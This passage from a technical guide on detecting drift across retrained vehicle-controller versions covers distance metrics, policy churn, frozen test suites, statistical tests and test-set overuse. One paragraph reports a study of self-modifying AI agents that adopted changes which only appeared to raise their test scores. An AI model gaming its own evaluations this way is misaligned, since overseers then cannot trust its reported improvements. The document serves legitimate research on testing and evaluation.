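$$D_n=\mathrm{dist}(\pi_0,\pi_n),\qquad L_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{dist}(\pi_{i-1},\pi_i)$$

If the following gap shrinks by 0.02 seconds with each weekly update, then after fifty updates the path length (the sum of the sizes of the changes) and the displacement (the difference between the first and last versions) are both 1.0 second. If the gap instead alternates between 2.00 and 2.04 seconds, the path length is 2.0 seconds and the displacement is zero.

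### Why displacement cannot exceed path length

The *triangle inequality* states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

$$\mathrm{dist}(\pi_0,\pi_2)\le \mathrm{dist}(\pi_0,\pi_1)+\mathrm{dist}(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

For the disagreement rate, the proof takes one sentence. If versions 0 and 2 choose different actions in some state, version 1 can't match both of them, so that state also counts toward at least one of the two weekly disagreements. Adding one version at a time extends the result to any number of updates:

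$$D_n\le D_{n-1}+\mathrm{dist}(\pi_{n-1},\pi_n)\le\dots\le L_n$$

Total variation and Wasserstein distance follow the same rule. So does the negative flip rate, because a scenario that version 0 passes and version 50 fails must have flipped from pass to fail in at least one of the fifty updates.

The rule holds only if every comparison uses the same states with the same weights. Suppose the engineer tests each summer update on that week's dry-road recordings, while the controller's behavior on snow slowly changes. Every weekly distance could be zero, and the displacement from version 0 measured in December could still be large. If the recorded displacement exceeds the path length, either the test states have changed or the measure doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

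A limit on each update therefore also limits the total change, but usually too loosely to be useful. If each update can change the gap by at most 0.05 seconds, fifty updates can change it by up to 2.5 seconds, which is more than the original gap. To guarantee that the total change stays within 0.30 seconds, the team would have to limit each update to 0.006 seconds, or 17 centimeters at highway speed.

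If an anchored limit keeps every version within a distance $r$ of the reference, any two versions are at most $2r$ apart, however many updates lie between them. Hussing and colleagues use similar reasoning to make separate training runs behave alike by pulling every run toward one fixed reference policy.

### Why KL divergences do not add up

Popular training methods limit the KL divergence of each update, so a manufacturer may already have a log of these values. Their sum can misstate the total change by a factor of a hundred.

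Take a *Gaussian policy*, which draws its command from a bell-shaped distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If an update shifts the mean to $\mu'$ and leaves the width alone, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{(\mu'-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If 100 updates each shift the mean by $0.02\sigma$ in the same direction, the KL divergence from each policy to the next is $0.02^2/2=0.0002$ *nats*, the unit used when the formula has natural logarithms. These 100 divergences sum to 0.02 nats. But the mean has moved by $2\sigma$ in total, so the divergence from the first policy to the last is $2^2/2=2.0$ nats.

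This happens because the formula squares the shift. After $n$ equal shifts in one direction, the divergence from the starting version is $n^2$ times that of a single shift, while the $n$ separate divergences add up to only $n$ times that of a single shift. In the running example with command noise of 0.1 m/s², the fifty weekly divergences sum to 2.1 nats, but the divergence from version 0 to version 50 is 105 nats.

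The sum can also be too high. If the 100 shifts alternate in direction, the last policy is identical to the first, and the divergence between them is zero. If each shift goes up or down at random, the expected divergence is 0.02 nats, equal to the sum. Adding up KL divergences therefore gives the right answer on average only if the updates have no common direction, and the engineer is trying to find out whether they have one.

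Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, worked out how bad the error can get over two updates when both the mean and the width may change. If the updates have small divergences $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the total is at most about

$$\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+2\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2}$$

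Two equal small updates can together produce four times the divergence of one. Earlier work put the limit at eight times, and researchers used that limit to extend a safety guarantee from one learning step to several. The factor can be larger for large updates, and two updates of 1 nat each can produce a total divergence of 8.1 nats. The exact worst case occurs when the mean stays the same and the distribution narrows at both updates, so an engineer who tracks only the average command would miss it.

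One remedy is to sum $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, which for shifts of the mean equals the size of the shift in standard deviations. Each of the 100 updates then counts as 0.02, and the sum is 2.0, which matches the true shift of $2\sigma$. The *Fisher–Rao distance* extends this idea to other changes in a distribution. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (Zaichyk, 2025) sums such distances to track how a learning system's data change over time, partly in response to the system's own actions. Total variation also works. In the 100-update example, the weekly values sum to 0.80, compared with 0.68 between the first and last versions.

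### Fifty noisy updates

In real retraining, the change in the following gap would vary from week to week. Suppose each weekly update changes the gap by an independent, normally distributed amount with a mean of −0.02 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds. About a third of the updates would then lengthen the gap, so a reviewer who looks at a few weeks of results would have trouble spotting the trend.

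The team sets a limit of 0.15 seconds on the change in any one update. This looks sensible, since it is three times the standard deviation. To trip it, an update must shorten the gap by 2.6 standard deviations more than the average or lengthen it by 3.4 standard deviations more. With $X$ for the weekly change and $Z$ for a standard normal variable,

$$P(|X|>0.15)=P(Z<-2.6)+P(Z>3.4)\approx 0.0047+0.0003=0.005$$

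Over fifty updates, the expected number of alarms is $50\times 0.005=0.25$, and the chance of no alarm is 78%. Meanwhile, the expected gap falls from 2.0 seconds to $2.0-50\times 0.02=1.0$ second. If the team rejects every update that triggers an alarm and retrains from the last approved version, the expected final gap is still only 1.04 seconds.

If the team instead allows a change of up to 0.30 seconds from the reference version, the limit is twice as loose but trips after about 15 updates on average, because a drift of 0.02 seconds a week covers 0.30 seconds in 15 weeks. (A fuller calculation gives 16 or 17, since the last update usually carries the gap a little past the limit.) At that point, the car follows at about 1.7 seconds instead of 1.0.

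The looser limit works better because drift and noise grow at different rates. After $n$ updates, drift has moved the gap by $0.02n$ seconds, while the noise has a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{n}$ seconds. Drift is therefore smaller than the noise after one update (0.02 seconds versus 0.05) but larger after fifty (1.0 second versus 0.35).

Tightening the limit on change between adjacent versions is a poor substitute. A limit of 0.05 seconds would reject about 18 of the 50 updates, many of them harmless, and the gap would still shrink by about 0.19 seconds on average.

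The anchored limit can trip without any systematic drift. If the average weekly change were zero, the gap after fifty updates would still differ from its original value by more than 0.30 seconds about 40% of the time. An alarm is therefore weak evidence of bias in the learning process, but it isn't a false alarm, because the car follows at a different distance from the one the safety team approved.

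### Policy churn in game-playing programs

The noise in that example is assumed, but Schaul and colleagues measured how much real learned policies change during training on 15 Atari games. They used two programs, DoubleDQN and R2D2, with three training runs per game. Both programs estimate how good each action is and prefer the one with the highest estimate. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps called *gradient updates*, each based on one batch of past experience. The researchers compared the current network with a copy one update older and counted the states in which the preferred action had changed.

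One gradient update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. The programs have different networks and training settings, and R2D2 learns from 80 times as much data per update, so none of these choices seems to be essential to churn. DoubleDQN makes about ten million updates in a full training run, and the changes continue even after scores level off, so its preferred action in an average state changes roughly a million times. Its path length is therefore about a million in units of disagreement, but its displacement can't exceed 1, which is the value when two policies disagree in every state.

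Disagreement between R2D2 policies rose quickly with the number of updates separating them, then leveled off, usually between 20% and 60%. A policy 100 updates later was not much more different than one 20 updates later. At 6% per update, the changes over 100 updates add up to a path length of about 6, so the displacement was a tenth of that or less. This is consistent with churn changing the policy's actions back and forth in the same subset of states.

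In a toy game called Catch, the researchers could calculate the best action in every state. Late in training, most of the churn was in states where the choice of action made no difference, and changes became rarer in states where it mattered. This is reassuring, but low churn doesn't necessarily mean that training is going well. In the Atari game Freeway, two of the three DoubleDQN runs collapsed to a score of zero, and they had much less churn than the run that worked.

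To find the cause of churn, Schaul and colleagues removed possible causes one at a time. Churn stayed high when they trained on data from a fixed policy, and also when they gave the network fixed targets to learn. It fell sharply when they froze every layer of the network except the last. They concluded that churn requires both noisy updates and a deep network, in which any update can affect every state. Churn also helped during training. The programs often learned well without deliberate random moves, apparently because churn made them try different actions, but performance often collapsed when the researchers removed both churn and random moves.

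Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found that churn in one update leads to more churn in later ones. An update changes the network's estimates in states outside the training batch, those changes distort the choice of actions, and the distorted choices affect the next update. They also found churn in methods for continuous control, including PPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO applies this limit to the states in the current batch, so behavior in other states can change by more than the limit without being detected.

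Their remedy, CHAIN, penalizes changes to the network's output on a separate batch of states. It reduced churn and usually improved learning. In one simulated task, a four-legged robot's final score rose from about 3,000 to 4,900 when they used CHAIN with an enlarged network. But the penalty only measures change from the immediately preceding network. Like an approval rule that compares only adjacent versions, it can suppress back-and-forth changes and still let the policy drift slowly in one direction.

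Churn may also get worse in a controller that keeps learning for years. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that churn increases as networks lose their ability to learn new tasks, and that a version of CHAIN helps with both problems. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* proposes to address this loss of learning ability with a network that combines a fixed pathway with one that learns.

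### Gradient updates are not released versions

An engineer can't predict how much behavior will change in a weekly release by multiplying the number of gradient updates by 9%, because a release bundles so many updates that the result would be far above 100%. The Atari programs also learned from scratch and chose among at most 18 actions, while a car controller starts from a working version and outputs continuous commands.

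When Schaul and colleagues gradually reduced the size of updates to zero in preliminary tests on another type of program, churn also fell to zero. A manufacturer that reduces update size this way before every release may see much less churn between releases than one that stops training abruptly.

A controller's performance can also depend on when training stops. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) studied simulated control tasks in which a policy's true performance rises and falls during training. Researchers usually keep either the last policy or the best one they tested, and both can be considerably worse than the best policy in the run. Part of the difference between two weekly versions may therefore come from when the manufacturer took each snapshot. Echevarrieta and colleagues recommend choosing the policy with a separate validation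 test, within a fixed computing budget.

Churn can persist despite an approval step if the step is too lenient. *PACE* (2026) examines AI agents that propose changes to themselves and keep those that appear to raise their test scores. When the agents accepted every apparent improvement, they adopted 13 to 21 changes per run. An audit that removed random variation from the agents' answers found that 72–100% of these changes were not real improvements. Accuracy on new questions fell by 4.9 percentage points for the weakest agent, while the strongest had no net loss. With a proper statistical test, the agents adopted fewer than one change per run. These are language-model agents, but their versions resemble a manufacturer's releases more closely than gradient updates do, because each version had to pass a test.

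### Comparing every version with every other

Adjacent and anchored comparisons use only a small part of the available information. With 51 versions, there are 1,275 possible pairs. To compare them all, the engineer needs to run each version only once on the same states and store its actions. A computer can then calculate the distances.

A small example shows what the extra pairs add. Suppose five versions, 0 to 4, keep these gaps in seconds:

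- directed drift: 2.00, 1.96, 1.92, 1.88, 1.84
- back-and-forth churn: 2.00, 1.96, 2.00, 1.96, 2.00
- a single jump: 2.00, 2.00, 1.84, 1.84, 1.84

The table gives the distance between every pair of versions, in seconds.

| Versions compared | Directed drift | Back-and-forth churn | Single jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
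| 3 and 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

The path length is 0.16 seconds in every column. Adjacent comparisons alone don't distinguish drift from churn, since the first four rows are identical for both. Displacement alone doesn't distinguish drift from a jump, since both end 0.16 seconds from the reference. The distances between all pairs of versions distinguish all three. Under drift, the distance grows with the number of updates between two versions. Under churn, it keeps returning to zero. A jump splits the versions into two groups, with zero distance within each group and the same distance between any two versions from different groups.

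In a longer and noisier series, the engineer can average the distances between all versions that are $k$ updates apart and see how the average grows with $k$. Steady drift doubles the distance when $k$ doubles. Independent random changes multiply it by about 1.4, the square root of 2. Churn within a limited set of states makes the distance level off, as it did in R2D2. For the noisy following gap, the mean squared distance between versions $k$ updates apart is

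$$0.0025\,k+0.0004\,k^2$$

where the first term comes from noise and the second from drift. Between neighboring versions, the noise term is about six times as large as the drift term. Between versions 0 and 50, the drift term is eight times as large as the noise term.

Drift is easiest to see between versions many updates apart, but the evidence is weakest there. Only one pair of versions is fifty updates apart, and the eleven pairs that are forty apart are far from independent because they share most of the same updates. A long run of chance changes in one direction can look like steady drift.

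The table can also show a return to old behavior. If a new version is very close to version 12 and far from every version since, the manufacturer may have restored version 12's behavior by accident, perhaps by training on an old data file.

### What the ratio of displacement to path length reveals

Dividing displacement by path length gives a number between 0 and 1, provided the distance obeys the triangle inequality and the path length isn't zero. The ratio is 1 when no change canceled another, and near 0 when most of the movement left no net effect. In the noisy example, the expected path length is 2.15 seconds and the expected displacement is about 1.0 seconds, so the ratio is roughly 0.47. Without drift, it would be about 0.14.

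Tang, Zhang and Hao (2023), in *The Ladder in Chaos*, calculated the inverse of this ratio for each parameter of networks that were learning to control simulated robots. They found that parameters moved much farther in total than the distance between their starting and final values. When they broke the movement down into separate directions, the networks advanced almost steadily along one main direction and oscillated in the others. This suggests that large fluctuations can obscure a slow trend. But a random walk with many parameters produces a similar pattern, so the pattern doesn't prove that the training had a consistent direction. The study also measured parameters, which are a poor guide to behavior.

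The ratio depends on how often the engineer takes a snapshot. Schaul and colleagues note that counting fewer intermediate policies changes the measured total. If the engineer compares only every fifth version in the noisy example, the expected path length falls from 2.15 to 1.23 seconds and the ratio rises from 0.47 to about 0.8, even though the cars' behavior is the same. So two manufacturers with different release schedules can't compare their ratios directly.

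Measurement error has the opposite effect. Suppose each test measures the gap with a random error of 0.02 seconds. Testing a frozen controller 51 times would then give a path length of about 1.1 seconds and a ratio near zero. These results would wrongly suggest heavy churn.

The choice of distance can matter even more. In the original example, the gap shrinks by 0.02 seconds every week, so the ratio is 1 when the engineer measures time gaps. But any two versions command slightly different accelerations in almost every state, so their disagreement rate is close to 100%. Measured by disagreement rate, the path length is about 50 and the displacement is about 1, so the ratio is 0.02, which makes the same steady drift look like almost pure churn.

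Path length still matters when the ratio is low. Zaichyk points out that path length can keep growing while a system stays within a limited region, and proves that the average change per step limits how well current performance predicts performance at the next step. This result is about changing data, but a similar concern applies to versions. If behavior changes a lot every week, last week's road record is weaker evidence about this week's controller, even if the controller never moves far from the reference.

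An overall ratio can also hide drift in rare situations. Suppose that with each weekly update, a controller's ordinary commands alternately rise and fall by 0.02 m/s², while its emergency braking weakens by 0.08 m/s². After fifty updates, the ordinary commands are back where they started, but emergency braking is 4 m/s² weaker. If emergencies make up one in 10,000 states, the ratio is 0.0004 over all states in normal operation and 1 over emergencies alone.

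## What can a frozen set of test scenarios show?

An engineer can compare versions on the same situations by running each one through a *frozen scenario suite*, a fixed set of test situations with a fixed simulator, random seeds and scoring. If only the controller changes, any change in the results must come from it, but keeping everything else the same is hard.

### Choosing the scenarios

A grid of hazards and operating conditions is a good starting point for choosing scenarios. For the vehicle-following controller, the hazards might be hard braking by the vehicle ahead, a car that cuts in, a stopped truck that appears when the vehicle ahead changes lanes, and a sensor that loses the vehicle ahead in a curve. Combining these four hazards with three road surfaces, three speeds, and day or night gives 72 cells. Whoever builds the test set should have to explain any cell left empty.

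Engineers describe scenarios at four levels, which *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) traces to the German research project PEGASUS. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car cuts in on a wet road". An abstract scenario expresses it as formal constraints that a computer can check. A logical scenario gives ranges, such as a cut-in 10 to 40 meters ahead, and a concrete scenario gives exact values, such as 18 meters. Only concrete scenarios can go into a frozen suite, but the logical ones are worth storing too, because engineers can later draw new scenarios from the same ranges.

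Test scenarios can also come from past failures. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns one simulated collision into many test scenarios. The tool extracts the collision's cause, such as two vehicles whose routes conflict, and keeps it unchanged. A language model then proposes changes to the weather or the other vehicles, and the tool uses fixed rules to build the new scenarios.

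Scenarios in which one controller fails may be easy for another. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 policies for each of four simplified Atari games. They collected starting states from which one policy lost within ten steps, then tried them on 20 other policies of similar strength. The other policies lost 88% of the time in Space Invaders but only 24% of the time in Breakout.

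The team then used 15 policies to choose the scenarios. A scenario scored higher the more of these policies failed it, but at least one had to pass, which removed situations that may be impossible to survive. The other policies failed scenarios chosen this way more often, by 5 to 17 percentage points. But choosing only the hardest scenarios made a suite repetitive. In Space Invaders, the 2,500 hardest scenarios led to about 2 distinct observations per scenario, compared with 31 when the team also selected for variety.

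A manufacturer that has kept old versions of its controller could choose scenarios in the same way. Because such a suite consists of hard cases, its pass rate could not be used to estimate the pass rate on ordinary roads and would be useful only for comparing versions.

### Building and running the suite

Once the scenarios exist, the procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the starting state and all randomness. Betten and colleagues define a test case as an initial state plus a key that determines every random event in the simulator. If the policy itself acts at random, fix its seed as well.
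2. Write down the scoring rules before the first run, including how to score a run that crashes or never reaches the hazard.
3. Store a *hash* of every file, including the simulator and the scoring code. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone edits the file.
4. Keep every old version in a form that still runs, together with the libraries and settings it needs.
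5. Run the reference version and each new version on the full suite, and never overwrite an earlier result.
6. Save the full trajectory of each run as well as the pass or fail.

The second step prevents a mistake that Huo and colleagues found in their tests of a video model. When they deliberately changed the scoring, accuracy rose even though the number of tests the model got right fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy counted only the decided tests, and the new scoring left more tests undecided.

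A controller suite can have the same problem. Version 50 may follow the car ahead so closely that a simulated car has no room to cut in. The run then ends without a collision, and a careless scorer would record a pass even though the hazard never occurred. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for robot arms, keeps such cases in the total and reports separately how often the planned event took place.

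Stored results make later comparisons quick, but the engineer still has to choose the right versions to compare. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) presents a tool for text classifiers that hashes a fixed set of tests and saves each version's answers. Whenever the team accepts a version, its answers become the new baseline, so the tool compares each new version only with the last accepted one. It also uses only examples that both versions classify correctly. That subset changes from one pair to the next, so adding up the results of successive comparisons would not give the total change. An engineer who kept the first version's answers could compare them directly with the latest version's in seconds.

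The running example shows why trajectories matter. Suppose that in one scenario both cars travel at 29 m/s and the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s². The controller's car starts braking half a second later and, on worn tires, manages only 6 m/s². It needs a gap of 32 meters to stop in time. Version 0 follows at 58 meters and stops with 26 to spare. Versions 1 to 44 also pass, and version 45 is the first to collide. The pass/fail record therefore stays the same for 44 weeks, even though the trajectories show the remaining distance shrinking by 58 centimeters every week.

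### When the same test gives different results

Fixing the scenario and the seed doesn't guarantee the same outcome. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, used eight published methods to generate 6,158 simulated scenarios for Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The car collided in 658 of them. The team ran each scenario nine more times with the same software. Each rerun reproduced 564 to 598 of the collisions, and 471 (72%) happened every time.

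The cause was timing. Apollo's modules run in parallel and exchange messages, and small delays change which messages the planning module has received when it computes a path. The planning module always computes the same path from the same messages. Huai and colleagues recorded the messages, worked out which ones the module had used at each step, and fed them back to it directly. Every replay reproduced the faulty path in all 658 cases. Of about 231,000 planned paths, the replays matched 97% exactly, while an average rerun of the full scenarios matched 0.5%.

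Replays preserve rare failures well, but they are open-loop tests, so the recorded traffic can't react to the new version. A failure also counts as gone once the module stops planning a path close to the faulty one, even though the new path could lead to a different collision.

The reruns also show that a suite built from past failures can make an update look better than it is. An engineer who froze those 658 scenarios and tested the same software again would see 60 to 94 fewer collisions. If an update had come out in between, the engineer would probably credit it for the drop. The engineer can avoid this by rerunning the reference version after choosing the scenarios and using only the new results as the baseline. Running that version once more shows how many results change by chance.

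Huai and colleagues repeated the experiment with Autoware, another open-source driving system, using the test suite from the foundation that maintains it. Reruns varied less, and the median difference between planned paths stayed below one meter. The researchers think this is because in many of the scenarios the car drives straight ahead with little traffic nearby. Such scenarios give stable results but would probably not reveal most of the changes that matter for a vehicle-following controller.

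### Counting lost and gained scenarios

Suppose the reference version and a new version both run on the same $n$ scenarios. Let $b$ be the number of lost scenarios, which the reference passes and the new version fails (the negative flips from the earlier section). Let $c$ be the number of gained scenarios, which the reference fails and the new version passes. The net loss is $(b-c)/n$. Scenarios that both versions pass or both fail don't show which version is better.

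*McNemar's test* asks whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain. If the new version were no better or worse than the reference, each changed scenario would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The probability of at least $b$ losses among $b+c$ changes would then be

$$p=\sum_{i=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

With 12 losses and 3 gains, the one-sided version of the test, which looks only for deterioration, gives a $p$ of 1.8%. This is fairly strong evidence that the new version is worse. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot policies, uses the two-sided version, which looks for change in either direction. It computes the exact probability for fewer than 25 changes and an approximation for larger numbers. For the earlier controller that lost 10 scenarios and gained 15, the two-sided $p$ is 42%, so the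 apparent improvement could easily be luck.

LIBERO-MAX applies the test on a large scale. It contains 8,000 pairs of simulated robot-arm tasks. Both runs in a pair have the same starting state, random seed and first actions, but then an event occurs in only one of them, such as the target moving or the camera shifting. The pairs therefore measure how an event affects one policy, not how an update changes it, but the arithmetic is the same. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 policies, and the success rate of each fell by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. One of the best, MolmoAct2, lost 1,336 tasks and gained 264, for a net loss of 13.4 points.

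### How many scenarios are enough?

Let $d$ be the share of scenarios whose result differs between the two versions, and $\delta$ the net loss. In a suite of $n$ scenarios, chance makes the measured net loss vary with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{d/n}$. To detect a loss reliably, $\delta$ has to be several times larger than this. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n\approx\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,d}{\delta^2}$$

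The value of $z_\alpha$ depends on the false-alarm rate the engineer will accept, and $z_\beta$ depends on the test's *power*, which is how often it should detect a real loss. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the values are 1.645 and 0.842, and the square of their sum is about 6.2.

Suppose a weekly update changes the result in 1% of scenarios, with a net loss of 0.2%. Detecting that loss takes about 15,500 scenarios. After 20 such updates, the net loss against the reference is 4%, because net losses add up exactly. The share of changed scenarios, $d$, could be as high as 20%, but suppose it is 12% because some have changed back. Detecting the 4% loss then takes only about 460 scenarios. The required number is proportional to $d$, which is 12 times larger, and inversely proportional to the square of the loss, which is 20 times larger.

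With a suite of 1,000 scenarios, an adjacent comparison would detect the weekly loss at most one time in six. An anchored comparison after 20 updates would detect the accumulated loss 98% of the time. An engineer who relied on 20 weekly comparisons would also have up to a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing was wrong. The engineer could correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test, but each test would then detect even fewer real losses.

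Pairing greatly reduces the number of scenarios needed. If the engineer ran the two versions on separate random sets of scenarios, and both passed about 95%, detecting a 0.2% loss would take about 150,000 scenarios for each version instead of 15,500.

The formula assumes that the scenarios are independent. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026), which compares software agents, warns that several random seeds on the same task may not count as independent pairs. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) ran each robot scene three times and therefore treated the three results as one cluster in its main analysis. Dependence between scenarios can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose a suite of 15,500 scenarios consists of 100 basic situations with 155 variants each, and results within a situation have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the sample size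 by $1+154\times 0.1=16.4$, so the suite is equivalent to only about 950 independent scenarios. That is plenty for the anchored comparison after 20 updates, but far too few for the weekly one.

Most published robot tests are much smaller than this. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reviewed 13 recent papers and found that they typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition. Detecting a 5-point difference with paired pass/fail results takes 600 to 1,500 trials. The Toyota Research Institute's published practice is more careful. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, reports that the institute's team runs 50 trials per task on real robots and 200 in simulation, in random order, and that the people running them don't know which policy they are testing. If one policy passes and the other fails on 30% of paired trials, the formula above implies that 50 pairs can reliably detect a loss of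 about 19 points, and 200 pairs a loss of about 10. These sample sizes are large enough for choosing between research prototypes but too small for detecting small weekly losses.

Using trajectories can reduce the number of scenarios needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which needed up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed-size test. The test distinguished between policies faster when it scored partial progress instead of pass or fail. In the running example, each update reduces the remaining distance by 58 centimeters on average. If this change varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 3 meters, about 165 scenarios would be enough to detect a single week's change.

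### How developers wear out a test

Repeated use makes a suite less reliable, even if everyone is honest. Developers who learn that version 12 fails scenario 307, a cut-in, will fix the controller's behavior in that scenario, perhaps without improving its response to cut-ins in general. Or they may train several candidates each week and release the one with the best score, which is partly due to luck.

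Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used a simulation to measure how much reusing a test set can inflate a score. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the labels with better than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst combined 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then scored the result on the same test set. The reported accuracy was over 63%.

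Their solution, *Thresholdout*, limits what the analyst learns. It compares the training score with the test score. If the two are close, it reports only that. Otherwise, it returns a corrected score with random noise added. In the same experiment, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%.

Even a pass or fail reveals something about the test. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculate how large a test set must be to allow for this. After 50 weekly results there are $2^{50}$ possible histories, and developers could respond to each history with a different controller. The test has to be accurate for all the controllers they might submit. If there are $N$ of them, and the measured pass rate should be within $\varepsilon$ of the true one except with probability $q$, the required number of scenarios is

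$$n=\frac{\ln(N/q)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a single test with an error of at most 1 percentage point and 99.99% reliability, this gives about 46,000. The table shows the figures for 50 tests.

| What developers learn | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the suite retires | 66,000 |
| Only alarms, and the suite retires at the third | 96,000 |
| Pass or fail every week | 219,000 |

The middle row follows a second method from Dwork and colleagues, which allows many tests but only a limited number of failures. Developers learn little from a test that reports no failure, so there are only about 21,000 possible controllers instead of $2^{50}$. Running 219,000 half-minute scenarios at real-time speed takes about 1,800 computer hours per version, which a large manufacturer could manage. Renggli and colleagues also reduced the number of scenarios needed for common kinds of test by up to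 a factor of 100. Their system counts the uses of each test set and signals when the limit is reached and a new set is needed.

Competition organizers have the same problem, because contestants submit many entries and see a score each time. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how a contestant can exploit these scores. They submitted random answers to yes/no questions, kept the sets that scored above 50%, and combined them by majority vote. The combined entry scored much better than chance on the 4,000 questions behind the public ranking, but got only about half right on 8,000 others.

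Their remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats that best. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test questions, the worst-case error grows in proportion to $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$. With ordinary scores, it can grow much faster with $k$, in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$.

The Ladder would be a bad choice for monitoring drift because it guarantees an accurate score for the best entry so far. If a controller got worse every week for a year, the Ladder would keep showing the first week's score. A safety team needs a system that reports clear losses against the reference but not small changes.

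These worst cases may also be rare in practice. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a real Kaggle competition and found little sign of overfitting. The 50 best entries did slightly worse on the public questions than on the hidden ones, but chance could explain the difference. One possible reason for the lack of clear overfitting is that people who only check whether a new entry clearly beats their old one behave much like the Ladder. But an automated training process that picks the best of hundreds of candidates every week is closer to the simulated analyst, and it may continue for years.

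### Keeping part of the suite sealed

Like the competition organizers, the manufacturer can hide some of the scenarios. A team outside development would draw the hidden scenarios from the same logical scenarios as the open ones, run them perhaps once a quarter, and report only whether the loss against version 0 exceeds a limit. About 460 hidden scenarios are enough to detect the 4% loss in the example above, even if developers have tuned the controller to pass every open scenario.

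It takes more scenarios to show that tuning is the cause. Suppose the open portion shows no net loss, the sealed portion shows a net loss of 4%, and 12% of results have changed in each portion. Both measurements vary by chance, so reliably detecting the gap between them takes about 930 scenarios in each portion, twice as many as detecting the loss alone.

Developers can't fix a failure in a sealed scenario if they aren't allowed to see it. Renggli and colleagues release an old test set to the developers once its budget is used up. A safety team could similarly hand over a failed scenario and draw a replacement from the same ranges. Each team that gets its own results uses up the suite separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, under the Ladder, the required amount of test data grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A manufacturer that sends results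 to five suppliers should therefore plan its suite as if for five accounts.

Sealed scenarios can still go out of date. If nobody thought of electric scooters when choosing the scenarios, the sealed portion won't contain any either.

### Adding scenarios and replacing the simulator

A suite from the year of approval will miss new kinds of vehicles, road markings and weather, so the manufacturer has to add scenarios. If it simply switches suites, it can no longer tell a worse controller from a harder test. The solution is an *overlap run*, in which the engineer runs old versions on the new scenarios as well. Suppose the manufacturer introduces a new suite in week 25 and gets these pass rates:

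| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | 98% | 95% |
| Version 25 | 96% | 91% |

Version 25's latest result is 7 points below version 0's original one, but the overlap run shows that 3 of those points come from the harder suite. The controller has lost 2 points on the old scenarios and 4 on the new ones, so it has deteriorated more in the conditions that cars meet now. Renggli and colleagues point out that running one fixed model on successive test sets can track changes in the environment, and version 0 is the fixed model here.

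Overlap runs are fair only if the new scenarios don't come from one version's failures. In Betten and colleagues' Breakout experiment, the policy whose failures were used as scenarios lost in all of them, by definition, while equally strong policies lost in 24%. If all the new scenarios came from version 25's failures on the road, version 0 would look much safer than it is. The engineer can draw scenarios from several versions or choose them without looking at results, as Zhang and colleagues did.

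Saved trajectories can't replace an old version when a scenario is added later, because nobody recorded how version 0 behaves in it. The old software has to run on the new scenario, and it needs inputs it can read. If the manufacturer switches to a different radar in week 30, the simulator must still be able to produce the old radar's signals.

Simulators go out of use. Huai and colleagues produced their scenarios with test generators from earlier studies, but several of these generators relied on a simulator that its makers no longer maintained, so the team used new implementations on a different simulator. A manufacturer that expects such a change can run version 0 and the current version on the old and new simulators, using the same scenarios. Any change in version 0's results then comes from the simulator.

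Suppose the new simulator has a more realistic tire model, and version 0 now fails 30 scenarios that it used to pass. The engineer shouldn't count those failures as drift, but they still matter because the safety team approved version 0 based on the old braking distances.

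## What does running the reference version in shadow mode add?

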